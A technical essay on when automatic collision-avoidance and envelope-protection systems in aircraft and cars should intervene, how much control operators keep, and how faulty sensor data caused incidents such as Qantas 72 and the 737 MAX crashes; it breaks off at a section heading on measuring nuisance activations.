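Suppose a C-17 transport is flying at 310 knots (about 160 m/s) towards a long ridge that rises 600 m above the aircraft's altitude. If the aircraft can climb at 15 degrees, it has to start climbing about 2,240 m from the ridge, or 14 seconds away. Gahan lists its turning radius in a 60-degree bank as 4,913 feet (about 1,500 m), so it could instead start turning just over 9 seconds away and fly alongside the ridge. A system that can turn as well as climb can therefore wait four to five seconds longer before intervening. This ignores the time needed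 to enter either manoeuvre and assumes that there is no high ground to the side.

Trombetta (2016), in *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)*, tested a collision avoidance system on a Learjet using either three or five escape paths. The software projects every path forward and does nothing while at least one is clear. When all of them lead to a predicted collision, it chooses the one with the longest time before impact, a rule engineers call "last man standing". The aircraft can still escape by that path because the software includes a safety margin in its predictions.

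NASA's small drone applied the same rule to a straight climb and climbing turns to the left and right. Project manager Mark Skoog said the system consistently began its recoveries close to the last possible moment (Unmanned Systems Technology, *NASA Successfully Test Auto GCAS on Small UAVs*, 2012). The software ran on a smartphone aboard the drone, so it could keep working when the drone lost contact with the ground. Tech Briefs reports that researchers have demonstrated a similar system on a Cirrus SR22, a single-engine light aircraft.

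Gahan's later Learjet tests used five paths: a straight climb, two climbing turns and two steep level turns. For safety, many of the tests used virtual mountains. The predictions were not very accurate, and the aircraft strayed more than 300 feet from its predicted path in 117 of 120 test points. It still cleared the terrain in every case tested when the software updated its predictions 12.5 times a second, probably because each update started from the aircraft's actual position.

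The crews saw no tendency towards nuisance activations, even in flights past real terrain. The software often treated a turn towards the terrain as a usable escape, although the pilots said they would not have considered it. A system that includes such escapes will rarely interrupt a pilot too soon, but it may wait longer than the pilot would like.

It is not clear how many paths are enough. Trombetta concluded that three could be acceptable if all included a climb. Gahan found that the system used all five and suggested that five might be necessary. But the system's use of a path doesn't show that the aircraft would have crashed without it, since another path might have worked if the system had acted slightly earlier.

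### Braking or steering in a car

A driver approaching a stationary obstacle can also either brake or steer around it. A car travelling at speed v and braking with deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At its initial speed it would cover that distance in v/(2a) seconds, so it must start braking at least that long before it would hit the obstacle. With firm braking of 8 m/s², that is 0.87 seconds at 50 km/h and 1.74 seconds at 100 km/h.

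The latest time before impact at which a car can still steer clear of an obstacle does not depend on its speed. A car that accelerates sideways at a steady rate a moves a distance y to the side in √(2y/a) seconds. If it needs to move 2 m and can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s², that takes 0.89 seconds at any forward speed.

The last moment to avoid a collision by braking and the last moment to avoid it by steering coincide at about 51 km/h. Below that speed, automatic emergency braking (AEB) can wait until steering would no longer work and still stop the car in time. Above it, AEB can stop the car in time only by braking while the driver could still steer clear.

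| Speed | Last braking moment | Last steering moment | Impact speed if full braking waits for the last steering moment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 km/h | 0.52 s | 0.89 s | No impact |
| 50 km/h | 0.87 s | 0.89 s | No impact |
| 70 km/h | 1.22 s | 0.89 s | 36 km/h |
| 100 km/h | 1.74 s | 0.89 s | 70 km/h |
| 130 km/h | 2.26 s | 0.89 s | 101 km/h |

At 100 km/h, a system that brakes in time to stop will act 0.84 seconds before it is too late for the driver to steer around the obstacle. If the driver was about to change lanes, the braking will seem unnecessary. If the system waits that long, a driver who was not paying attention will hit the obstacle at 70 km/h. The "last man standing" rule does not solve this problem for a system that can only brake, because the last escape to disappear is steering, which only the driver can do.

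These figures leave out the time the brakes take to reach full force, and apply only if the next lane is empty. If a wet road halves the grip for both braking and steering, the two moments coincide at about 36 km/h, so the conflict begins at a lower speed. If the obstacle is a car moving steadily in the same direction, only the difference in speed matters for braking. A driver doing 100 km/h behind a car doing 60 km/h has a last braking moment of 0.69 seconds, so the conflict disappears.

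NHTSA's stricter standard requires cars to avoid hitting other vehicles at speeds well above 51 km/h. To avoid a stationary vehicle at those speeds, the system has to start braking while the driver can still steer around it. The system will therefore sometimes brake when the driver had a different plan.

Designers usually have the system intervene in stages. It first warns the driver, then brakes gently, and brakes fully only when a collision is nearly unavoidable. The milder steps disturb the driver little, so the system can take them earlier, when it is less certain that the driver needs help.

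Partial braking also makes the collision less severe. Suppose the car doing 100 km/h brakes at 3 m/s² from the last braking moment, then at 8 m/s² once the driver can no longer steer clear. It hits the obstacle at about 58 km/h, having lost about two thirds of its kinetic energy. Without the partial braking, it would hit at about 70 km/h, having lost about half.

A driver who takes one second to react and then brakes fully can stop from 100 km/h if a warning comes about 2.7 seconds before the collision. But a warning that early will also reach many drivers who had already seen the obstacle and were about to steer around it.

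## How much control the operator keeps

Even a well-timed intervention can conflict with what the operator is trying to do. A driver may steer while the car brakes, or a pilot may pull harder than the software allows. Designers have to decide whose command takes priority and, if the operator can override the automation, what the operator has to do to override it.

The two largest airliner manufacturers leave pilots different amounts of control. Airbus uses hard limits, which the pilot can't exceed with the ordinary controls. Boeing's 777 uses soft limits, which resist the pilot's input but which the pilot can override with deliberate force.

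### What an Airbus does with a full-back stick

Both manufacturers' designs are fly-by-wire: computers read the pilot's controls and send electrical commands to the control surfaces. Airbus calls the rules that turn stick movements into commands "control laws", and normal law applies when the system is working properly. According to Airbus, normal law limits the aircraft's speed, pitch, bank, load factor (the g it pulls) and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air).

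A wing produces more lift as its angle of attack grows, until the airflow breaks away and the wing stalls. In its 2010 report on US Airways flight 1549, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explains how the A320 prevents this. Once the angle passes a threshold, the software makes the stick's position set the angle directly. Pulling the stick fully back gives the maximum allowed angle, which is short of a stall. If the pilot lets go, the aircraft returns to the threshold angle and stays there. On flight 1549, shortly before landing, the threshold was 14.5° and the maximum 17.5°.

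Evans (1999) points out in *Safety in Avionics* that the load limit is 2.5 g, although a 50% safety factor suggests the structure can withstand about 3.8 g. A pilot who sees the ground ahead can pull the stick fully back, and the aircraft will pitch up to the best angle, retract its speed brakes and apply take-off thrust.

These protections survive any single equipment failure, but several failures may disable some or all of them. The aircraft then drops into alternate law, in which the pilot has to remember the limits and avoid exceeding them. Airbus has made more of the protections available in alternate law since 2020. In direct law, a further step down, the control surfaces just follow the stick and there are no protections.

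A weakness of hard limits is that a pilot who has learned that pulling fully back is safe must stop doing it just when several systems have failed. On flight 1549, which had lost thrust in both engines, the captain started the auxiliary generator long before the checklist called for it. The NTSB found that this kept the aircraft in normal law, the flight-control mode that includes stall protection.

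### How a 777 gives way

The Boeing engineer Bartley (2001) explains in *Boeing B-777* that the 777 deters the pilot from exceeding a limit but does not prevent it. If the pilot banks too steeply, a motor pushes back against the control wheel. The pilot can bank further by pushing harder than the motor.

Speed protection works through the trim, which pilots use to relieve the force on the control column. The pilot sets a reference speed, and the aircraft raises or lowers its nose to return to it. The software limits the reference speed to between a set minimum and the maximum operating speed. The pilot can override the minimum and fly slower, but only while holding the column back against a much heavier force that can't be trimmed away.

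The 777 also loses its envelope protection after enough failures, such as the loss of all airspeed and altitude data. Its pilots can bypass the main flight computers with a switch on the overhead panel. Evans notes that Airbus pilots have no single switch for this. Losing a soft limit should be less dangerous than losing a hard one, since a 777 pilot never learns to rely on the aircraft to block a command.

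### The case for each kind of limit

Evans reported the dispute through John Lauber, then head of Airbus's safety office in Washington, and Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot at the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union.

Lauber argued that most fatal accidents involve flying into the ground or losing control, and that hard limits help with both. With these limits, the pilot can immediately demand the aircraft's full performance without worrying about stalling or breaking it. Airline pilots rarely exceed 1.25 g in their whole careers, so few would know how to use a reserve above 2.5 g. The design is meant to keep the aircraft out of situations that require more than 2.5 g.

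Rogers replied that designers cannot foresee every situation, and Lauber conceded that they probably had not done so. Airbus's software includes a control law for abnormal attitudes, which Rogers took as evidence that the company expects its aircraft to leave the normal envelope occasionally. The pilot is ultimately responsible for the flight and should have access to all of the aircraft's performance. Rogers noted that hitting the ground damages an aircraft more than overstressing it does. He proposed a button on the stick that would raise the limit to 3 g with one press and 3.5 g with two.

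The approximation used earlier for a fighter's pull-up gives an idea of what the extra g is worth.

| Situation | Height lost at 2.5 g | Height lost at 3.5 g | Height lost in one second of hesitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10-degree descent at 130 m/s | 17 m | 10 m | 23 m |
| 30-degree dive at 200 m/s | 364 m | 219 m | 100 m |

In the shallow descent, a pilot who hesitates for one second for fear of pulling too hard loses three times as much height as the extra g allowed by a soft limit would save. In the steep dive, the extra g saves more height than the hesitation loses. Hard limits therefore suit the more common accident, in which a crew flies a working aircraft towards rising ground, and soft limits suit a rare, violent upset.

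The extra g is also available only at high speed. The most g a wing can produce is roughly (V/Vs)², where V is the aircraft's speed and Vs is its stall speed in level flight. An aircraft needs 1.58 times its stall speed to reach 2.5 g and 1.87 times to reach 3.5 g. At 1.3 times its stall speed, it will stall at about 1.7 g, so raising the load limit would not help.

Lauber objected that another half g could turn an incipient stall into a real one. A designer could address this by letting the button raise the load limit but not the limit on angle of attack. Lauber's other objection, that nobody had data on which to base training for such a button, is harder to answer.

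### China Airlines 006

Advocates of soft limits often cite China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747SP that lost power in one of its four engines over the Pacific in February 1985. According to the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the aircraft slowed, rolled onto its back and fell more than 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes. The load reached 4.8 g at about 30,600 feet and 5.1 g at about 19,100 feet, twice what an Airbus would allow. Large parts of the horizontal tail broke off. The crew regained control at about 9,500 feet and landed in San Francisco. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

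The flight shows that an airliner can survive far more than 2.5 g, but it is weak evidence that the crew needed to pull that hard. The crew had become disoriented in cloud and could not take the right action until they came out of it at about 11,000 feet and saw the horizon. Both g peaks had occurred well before then. The 5.1 g pull also replaced one danger with another, because the airspeed then fell to between 54 and 110 knots, well below the stall speed of about 155.

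There was also room for a gentler recovery. Even if the aircraft was diving at 60 degrees and 250 m/s when it passed 19,100 feet, which is probably steeper than it was, a steady 2.5 g pull-up would have lost about 7,000 feet and levelled it out some 12,000 feet above the sea. From 5,000 feet, the same dive would have been fatal at 2.5 g and possibly survivable at 5 g, which is the kind of case Rogers had in mind.

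Lauber replied that an Airbus would not have got into the dive, because its low-speed protection would have stopped the autopilot from holding altitude as the speed fell and let the aircraft descend to regain speed. That is plausible, since the 747 slowed for several minutes while its autopilot held it at 41,000 feet. But it is a manufacturer's account of what its product would have done. The 747SP had neither Airbus's hard limits nor the 777's soft ones, so the accident didn't test either.

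### US Airways 1549

Flight 1549 did test a hard limit. In January 2009 the plane, an A320, hit a flock of geese after leaving New York's LaGuardia Airport, lost almost all thrust in both engines, and landed on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived.

The NTSB found that the aircraft was in its angle-of-attack protection mode from 150 feet down to the water. The captain began pulling back on the stick at about 100 feet to raise the nose and soften the touchdown, and held it fully back for the last two seconds. The captain had meant to fly faster but was overloaded, and the aircraft was 15 to 19 knots below its lowest selectable speed during the last 200 feet. Repeated terrain warnings had probably suppressed the spoken low-speed warning.

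The protection helped because it let the captain pull fully back without risking a stall. If the aircraft had stalled at 50 feet, it would have dropped onto the river.

The protection also limited the captain's control. The aircraft touched the water at an angle of attack of 13° to 14°, about 3.5° below the maximum, even though he was commanding the maximum with the stick. *Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, a thread on a pilots' forum, quotes a technical study that traced this to a term in the software meant to damp phugoids, slow oscillations in which an aircraft trades height for speed. Below 100 feet, the term weakened the aircraft's response to the captain's pull on the stick. The FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, a page on the accident, says the protection inhibited the flare.

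The aircraft was descending at 12.5 feet per second when it hit the water, and the impact tore open the rear fuselage. Its certification for ditching had assumed 3.5 feet per second. It is hard to know how much the missing 3.5° contributed. The NTSB blamed the difficult flare partly on the low speed, and found that pilots without engine power were unlikely to meet the ditching targets anyway.

This case gives both sides some support. The designers had not tuned the software for a flare onto water without thrust, which supports Rogers's point about unforeseen situations. But Rogers's button would have been useless, because at 125 knots the wing could not have produced anywhere near 2.5 g. A soft limit on angle of attack might have allowed a gentler touchdown, or it might have let an overloaded captain stall the aircraft. The NTSB recommended teaching Airbus pilots that the software can weaken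 their inputs in this mode, which Airbus's training had not covered. It did not recommend removing the limit.

### What accident statistics can show

Airbus reports that accidents from loss of control in flight have fallen by 89% for the latest generations of airliners with envelope protection. This is good evidence that these aircraft lose control less often, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from envelope protection, because newer aircraft also differ in displays, engines and maintenance, and often in how airlines train their crews.

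The figure also doesn't help designers choose between hard and soft limits. It seems to pool the two designs, because Airbus lists the 777 and 787 among the aircraft with envelope protection. A direct comparison would be limited by the small number of accidents. If two equally safe fleets flew the same number of flights and had nine loss-of-control accidents between them, a split of six to three or more uneven would still occur about half the time.

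Accident counts also omit many relevant events, such as stalls that a hard limit prevented and nobody reported, and recoveries in which a pilot pushed through a soft limit. The industry has not settled the question either. SKYbrary's *SE040*, a safety recommendation for new airliner designs, calls for protection "using hard or soft limits". Faulty sensors complicate the comparison, because a limit that the pilot can't exceed is most dangerous when the software has wrong data about the aircraft's state, as on Qantas flight 72 and in the 737 MAX accidents.

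### How Auto GCAS and automatic braking yield

The Auto GCAS team started with a soft design, which let pilots override the recovery at any time, but later moved away from it. *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an account of the 1998 test flights on the website F-16.net, reports that the team initially chose this design because pilots insisted on final authority. Tests then showed that even a slight input in the wrong direction took the aircraft below the minimum height. In one kind of recovery, a 0.3-second override led to the loss of hundreds of feet of altitude. That figure is plausible because the jet in one demonstration was descending at about 900 feet per second when the recovery began, so a 0.3-second delay alone would have used up 270 feet.

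The team let the pilot keep some control during a recovery. The software ignored roll and yaw commands but let the pilot pull harder, up to the limit on angle of attack. The pilot could cancel the recovery by pressing a paddle switch at the base of the stick or by pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force. The version in service also lets the pilot override it, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, though the details may differ from those of the test aircraft.

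This arrangement treats inputs differently according to their likely effect. Pulling harder usually helps an aircraft that is about to hit the ground, while rolling during the pull-up turns some of the lift sideways. A forum thread, *Auto-GCAS at work*, reports that the unconscious F-16 student rescued in 2016 woke up during the recovery and pulled back, raising the load from 5 g to 9.1 g. The system had no conflict to resolve, because the student and the software were both pulling up.

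Cars usually give the driver more authority. In many models, accelerating hard or steering sharply cancels automatic emergency braking, although the details vary. Sharp steering suggests the driver has seen the hazard and plans to steer around it. A driver who accelerates may be clearing a junction, or may know the road ahead is empty and a lorry is close behind.

### Telling a deliberate override from panic

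The accelerator is a more ambiguous signal than the steering wheel, because a frightened driver who means to brake sometimes presses the wrong pedal. Pedal force is a poor way to tell a deliberate press from a mistaken one, since people in a panic tend to push hard.

A separate control such as the paddle switch is harder to operate by accident, and pressing it shows that the pilot knows the system is acting. Other aircraft use similar methods. Evans describes a button on the Embraer EMB-145's control yoke that disables the stick pusher, which forces the nose down before a stall. On the MD-90, the pilot gets emergency thrust by pushing the throttles past a physical stop. But any special gesture takes time to remember and perform, and an operator who has never practised it may not manage it in the one or two seconds available.

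A deliberate override can also be wrong. On China Airlines 006, the recorder shows the control wheel turned as much as 59° to the right when the aircraft was already banked steeply that way. The crew believed their attitude displays had failed, but the NTSB concluded that the crew were disoriented. Pilots in that state might well push through a soft limit or press an override button because they think the aircraft is wrong.

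Designers therefore have to consider how often overrides are right, as well as how often they are deliberate. Suppose AEB activates 100 times unnecessarily for each time it is needed. Drivers deliberately override 20% of the unneeded activations, and in 1% of the needed ones they press the accelerator by mistake. A system that always lets the driver override it will be right to do so 2,000 times for each time it is wrong. That ratio doesn't prove that the system should always allow overrides, because the one mistake may cause a serious crash, while most of the 2,000 correct overrides only spare someone a jolt.

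If engineers reduce unneeded activations to one for each needed one, the ratio falls to 20 to 1. The argument for obeying the operator therefore weakens as unneeded activations become rarer. This may partly explain why designers could justify locking out some of the pilot's commands in Auto GCAS, which activates at the last moment with no time to spare, while AEB generally does not lock out the driver's.

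### Giving control back

An override also has to end safely. The 1998 Auto GCAS test aircraft returned control to the pilot once its flight path pointed above the terrain, and announced "You got it!" If the aircraft was too slow to climb properly, it called for more power. When the jet barely reached the minimum height over a peak, the intervention was so brief and gentle that the test team compared it to a speed bump.

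Returning control quickly suits a pilot who was distracted, but it may hand the aircraft to someone who is still unconscious. The climb at the end of the recovery gives the pilot some time, and the system can act again if the aircraft descends towards the ground. A pilot without a fighter pilot's training might be better off if the autopilot stayed engaged, one of the options LeClair and colleagues list for light aircraft.

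Limits on a command avoid the problem because the operator never hands over control. When an Airbus pilot relaxes a full-back stick, the angle of attack falls at once, and when a 777 pilot stops pushing, the aircraft can return towards its normal range.

China Airlines 006 shows the danger of returning control abruptly, although the automation was an ordinary autopilot. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot turned the control wheel further left to counter the dead engine, up to its limit of 22.9°. It could not use the rudder, and the captain did not. Evans writes that the autopilot then disconnected itself, but the NTSB reports that the captain disconnected it. At about that time the aircraft was banked 64° to the right, and within a few seconds the wheel had returned to the centre, removing the correction. The captain took over an aircraft that was already falling out of control, without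 having felt how much correction the autopilot was applying.

When an automatic system hands back control, the aircraft or car should be stable without it, or the system should make clear what the operator has to do. For example, after automatic emergency braking stops a car on a slope, the driver or the car itself has to keep the brakes on.

The table compares what happens when the operator and the system disagree. It leaves out switches that turn a system off for a whole trip, because they raise different problems.

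| System | Who wins | What the operator does | How long it lasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airbus, normal law | Software | Nothing on the stick will exceed the limit | While normal law is active |
| Airbus, alternate or direct law | Pilot, wherever a protection has dropped out | Moves the stick as usual | While the protection is unavailable |
| Boeing 777, normal mode | Pilot | Pushes or pulls harder than the added resistance | While the pilot keeps up the force |
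| Boeing 777, direct mode | Pilot | Uses the disconnect switch | While the switch stays in that position |
| Auto GCAS (1998 test aircraft), roll and yaw | Software | Nothing, short of cancelling the recovery | Until the recovery ends |
| Auto GCAS (1998 test aircraft), extra pull | Pilot, up to the limit on angle of attack | Pulls back on the stick | While the pilot pulls |
| Auto GCAS (1998 test aircraft), whole recovery | Pilot | Presses the paddle switch or pushes with 19 pounds of force | The rest of that recovery |
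| AEB in many cars | Driver | Presses the accelerator hard or steers sharply | Usually the rest of that activation |

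## Keeping a faulty intervention from causing an accident

Letting software overrule a pilot is reasonable only while the software has correct data. In 2008, false readings caused the protections on an Airbus A330 to push the plane's nose down in level flight. A related failure led to the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019.

### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, the A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 315 people on board. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the report by Australia's official accident investigator (ATSB), one of the aircraft's three air data units began sending occasional false values to the flight-control computers. The autopilot disconnected and the captain took over.

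Two minutes later, the nose dropped abruptly to 8.4° below the horizon. The captain immediately pulled back on the stick, but it had no effect for about two seconds. The aircraft descended 690 feet before it began climbing. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes after the first, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

The aircraft lost little height, but the first dive threw people who weren't strapped in against the ceiling. It injured 119 people, 12 of them seriously. Where investigators could establish seat-belt use, 7% of people wearing a belt needed hospital treatment, compared with 32% of those sitting without one.

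### How the false readings passed the filter

The computers compared the three angle-of-attack readings 25 times a second. If one reading differed too much from the median for more than a second, they ignored that unit for the rest of the flight.

However, they calculated control commands from the average of sensors 1 and 2 instead of the median. Sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right side of the aircraft, so both can be wrong in the same way when the aircraft slips sideways. The median would then be one of their wrong values, even if sensor 1 was correct.

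If sensor 1 or 2 suddenly deviated, the computers held the last good average for 1.2 seconds. They then accepted the next average without comparing the three sensors or limiting how fast the value could change. Airbus's simulations reproduced the first dive with this sequence:

1. Sensor 1's reading jumps, and the computers hold the last good value of 2.3°.
2. The false reading ends within a second, so the computers do not reject the unit.
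3. When the 1.2 seconds are up, sensor 1's reading has jumped again, to 50.6°. The computers average this with sensor 2's correct 2.3° and get about 26°.
4. The second false reading ends, but a limit on the rate of change makes the average fall back slowly.

The computers responded as if the aircraft were about to stall. They moved the elevators 10° nose-down, 4° for stall protection and 6° to counter a tendency to pitch up at high speed. For about 1.8 seconds, the captain's stick did not affect pitch. The rate limit, which normally softens sudden errors, made this one last longer.

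Having several computers did not prevent a second dive. The first computer's self-monitoring detected a mismatch in the elevator position, and another computer took over, but it processed angle of attack in the same way. The second dive was milder partly because the aircraft switched to alternate law as the dive began, which removed the stall protection.

Other parts of the design reduced the danger. Below 500 feet, stall protection acts only if the high reading lasts two seconds, by which time the computers would have rejected the faulty unit. The high-speed correction does not operate during a normal approach. The ATSB therefore considered a worse outcome very unlikely and classed the event as hazardous rather than catastrophic.

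Airbus redesigned the algorithm and gave crews a procedure for the fault, and the manufacturer of the air data unit modified the unit to detect such errors better. The dive was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours, which the ATSB says was within the permitted rate for a hazardous failure. A single event is weak evidence about the true rate, which could be several times higher. Peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations had all missed the flaw during development. Airbus had considered that two sensors might fail in the same way, but had not fully considered repeated false readings from one.

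### MCAS and the 737 MAX

The FAA certified the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) as a handling aid, not a general protective override. Albright (2019) explains in *Case Study Lion Air 610* that the MAX's larger engines would have made it unstable in some rare conditions. Boeing used MCAS to counter this without applying for a new type certificate or requiring more pilot training. The software moved the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable part of the tail, to push the nose down at high angles of attack.

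The two crashes therefore provide little evidence of how often protective overrides fail. They are still relevant to the design of these overrides, because a pilot faces much the same problem when either kind of system pushes the nose down in response to false data.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed the following March, killing 157. Indonesia's official report on the first crash, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), found that MCAS was vulnerable because it relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

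Each MCAS activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5°. If the pilot moved it back with the trim switches and the false reading continued, MCAS could activate again five seconds later, so the limit on each activation did not limit the total movement. A pilot who reversed only 1.5° each time would have 4° of unwanted nose-down movement after four rounds.

Pilots also had little chance of recognising the cause. According to Newser's *737 Max Sensor Faulted in Lion Air Crash*, neither the flight manual nor crew training mentioned MCAS. The false reading also set off a stall warning and made the two pilots' speed and altitude displays disagree, so the crew had to diagnose several apparent problems at once.

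In its hazard assessment, Boeing had classed an unwanted activation as "major", one step below "hazardous". AirlineRatings reports that Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer. Boeing also did not consider repeated false activations in the assessment. The Indonesian investigators concluded that the assumptions about pilots were wrong and did not support the "major" rating.

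DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that the investigators blamed mechanical problems and inadequate pilot training as well as design flaws, and Albright worries that the attention to Boeing will obscure the need for better training. The crew of the aircraft's previous flight had stopped the same fault by cutting power to the stabiliser motor. But it is not safe to assume that every crew will find this remedy, especially when nobody has told them that the system exists.

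In a statement on the Indonesian report, Boeing described three changes to MCAS. It now activates only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree, it activates only once in response to a false reading, and the pilot can always overcome its maximum effect with the control column. Any one of these changes would probably have made the Lion Air fault much easier to survive. Requiring the sensors to agree would probably have prevented the activations, because only one sensor was wrong.

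### Checking the data and stopping when in doubt

If a sensor gives a dangerously wrong reading once in 100,000 flight hours, a system that relies on it alone will act wrongly about as often. If two such sensors must agree and they fail independently, both will be wrong in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours.

Ice or a maintenance error can affect both sensors, so their failures are not independent. If 1% of failures affect both sensors in the same way, the system will act wrongly once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often as it would if failures were independent.

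A system with two sensors can detect that they disagree but can't tell which one is wrong, so it has to stop. A third sensor allows it to continue by majority vote. That is valuable on an A330, whose pilots rely on its protections, but it requires more complicated logic, and two faulty sensors that agree can outvote the correct one. If an aircraft can fly safely without the system, the system should usually stop when its sensors disagree.

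The FAA VAIL project follows this rule in its version of Auto GCAS. If the software cannot verify the aircraft's attitude, it inhibits itself, because a recovery based on a false attitude could fly the aircraft into the ground. LeClair and colleagues propose that Auto GCAS should go into standby when data on position, altitude or airspeed become too inaccurate. They also advise against using barometric altitude as a backup for satellite positioning, although the standards for terrain warnings allow it. An inaccurate height estimate may be good enough for a warning that the pilot can check, but not for an automatic manoeuvre.

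The map needs similar checks. LeClair and colleagues report that nearly all the major or hazardous problems first found in military Auto GCAS involved terrain data that were inaccurate, corrupted or missing.

Self-inhibition removes protection when a pilot may need it, since a failed instrument can also disorient the pilot. It also works only if the system detects the bad data. On Qantas 72, the faulty unit marked its false air data as valid, so the computers could detect the error only by comparing the data with other sources.

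### Limiting force, duration and repetition

Some false data will pass any check, so designers also have to limit what the system can do in response. LeClair and colleagues propose keeping the collision software separate from the autopilot. The software would request a manoeuvre, and the autopilot would fly it at its normal rates and within its own limits. A fault in the software could then command a wrong turn or climb, but could not drive a control surface to its mechanical stop.

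The drawback is that the recovery is weaker. Certified autopilots generally pull less than 2 g, so they have to begin a recovery earlier. Flight tests by LeClair and colleagues suggest that light aircraft can partly make up for this by having several escape paths.

Requiring a dangerous reading to persist before the system acts can filter out brief errors. The A330's stall protection uses a two-second rule near the ground for this purpose. But two seconds is longer than the entire nuisance budget of Auto GCAS, so the same delay would make a ground recovery either too late or annoyingly early. Auto GCAS could instead require three consecutive predictions of a collision, which would take about a quarter of a second at the rate the F-16 calculates them. That would filter out a momentary error, but not one as long as the second false reading on Qantas 72, which lasted at least 0.4 seconds.

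A rule of one activation per fault suits MCAS but not every system, because Auto GCAS may have to rescue an unconscious pilot twice. An unconscious pilot does not resist, whereas the Lion Air pilots repeatedly trimmed against MCAS. Designers could therefore allow repeated activations by default, but block them when the pilot has opposed the last one and the system has no new evidence of danger. However, a disoriented pilot could then sometimes prevent a needed rescue.

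Even a correct manoeuvre becomes dangerous if it continues too long. LeClair and colleagues warn that an aircraft that clears a ridge after 45° of a planned 180° turn may hit other terrain if it completes the turn. Levelling off immediately could also send it back towards the original hill. They recommend that the aircraft keep climbing on the heading it was on when the threat cleared, or that control return to the pilot if the flying requires it.

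### Announcing the intervention and stopping it

Too many alerts can hide an important one. On Qantas 72, stall and overspeed warnings kept sounding for the rest of the flight, and the crew could not silence them. New caution messages kept displacing old ones on the screen. None of the messages before the first dive indicated a problem with the flight controls.

LeClair and colleagues recommend that Auto GCAS show a silent visual cue just before it activates, then play a sound and display a prominent visual warning when it takes control. These signals should differ clearly from those for ordinary autopilot mode changes. The visual warning should stay on while the terrain is a threat, even if the pilot disconnects the system. Such signals help a pilot stop a false intervention and make a startled pilot less likely to cancel a real rescue.

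The pilot also needs a way to regain control immediately. LeClair and colleagues expect designers to use the aircraft's normal autopilot disconnect, which pilots already know how to find. A separate switch that the pilot must identify during the emergency would be much less useful.

A disconnect helps most with a fault that lasts or repeats, as on the 737 MAX. It would have done little for Qantas 72, because the first wrong command ended after about 1.8 seconds, before anyone could have diagnosed it. For such a short fault, the limits on force matter more.

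### How much risk to accept

In certification, the more severe a failure is, the less often it may happen. LeClair and colleagues propose grading severity largely by what the pilot must do to stay safe. They rate a nuisance activation as minor and an erroneous one as major or hazardous.

Their limits are a contractors' proposal to the FAA, not FAA policy. The table compares them with the usual limits for a light single-engine aircraft.

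| Failure | Grade | Usual limit | Proposed limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erroneous activation that creates a collision risk near an airport | Hazardous | 1 in 100,000 flight hours | 1 in 10,000 |
| Erroneous activation that creates a collision risk en route | Hazardous | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Attempted rescue that ends in a collision | Catastrophic | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |

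LeClair and colleagues say both limits on erroneous activations depart from normal practice, but for light aircraft only the limit near airports is looser than usual. The difference is greater for the largest aircraft covered by the same rules, which are allowed only one hazardous failure in 10 million hours.

Their main argument is that ordinary safety analysis starts with a normal flight and estimates how often equipment will make it dangerous, whereas a collision avoidance system acts when the flight is already in danger. The system can fail sometimes and still save lives, provided it does better than an average pilot would from the same point and lowers the overall risk ratio. They also argue that requiring more elaborate autopilots could make the system too expensive for light aircraft and so prevent it from saving any lives.

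The system that tells airliner pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft is a precedent. LeClair and colleagues took their numbers from the FAA's guidance for it.

### Objections to the proposed limits

The main argument justifies accepting failed rescues better than erroneous activations, which endanger a pilot who was safe. LeClair and colleagues therefore set stricter limits for erroneous activations, but they still accept more risk than usual near airports, where aircraft are low and there is little time to correct a mistake. Suppressing activations there should keep the actual rate well below the limit.

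The precedent is also imperfect because the FAA's figures cover false instructions to a pilot, who has a chance to notice the error before manoeuvring. A false Auto GCAS activation moves the aircraft before the pilot has that chance.

As a rough calculation, suppose a fleet flies 10 million hours a year, a tenth of them near airports, and the system only just meets the limits while preventing 12 ground collisions a year. It would create a collision risk 100 times a year near airports and 90 times elsewhere. Pilots would have to stop about 94% of these dangerous activations for the system to prevent as many crashes as it causes. If they stopped 95%, it would cause between nine and ten crashes a year. If they stopped 90%, it would cause 19.

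The fleet figures are invented, and a good system should do much better than the limits require. But the 737 MAX shows why designers should not assume a high success rate. LeClair and colleagues expect pilots to correct most erroneous activations in clear daylight, but acknowledge that pilots in cloud would first have to check other instruments. They therefore require dedicated alerts and emergency procedures.

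A system that failed in every rescue could still meet the limit of one failed rescue in 1,000 hours, because fatal accidents are so rare. The requirement to outperform an average pilot is much more useful, although it is harder to test.

Flight tests alone cannot show that a system meets limits this strict. LeClair and colleagues based their proposal on 61.3 hours of test flying. Even with no dangerous activations, that would show with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about one in 20 hours. Showing that the rate was below one in 100,000 hours would take about 300,000 hours without an event. LeClair and colleagues therefore call for large numbers of randomised simulations of varied conditions and errors. Simulations can cover far more flying, but they test only the kinds of fault that engineers have thought to include.

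## Measuring unneeded interventions before and after release

Nuisance activations are easier to count than dangerous ones because they are far more common and can occur when nobody is in danger. Engineers only need to run the software on ordinary flights or drives and record when it would have acted. But the count means little unless they decide beforehand how many activations are too many.

### Setting a numerical goal

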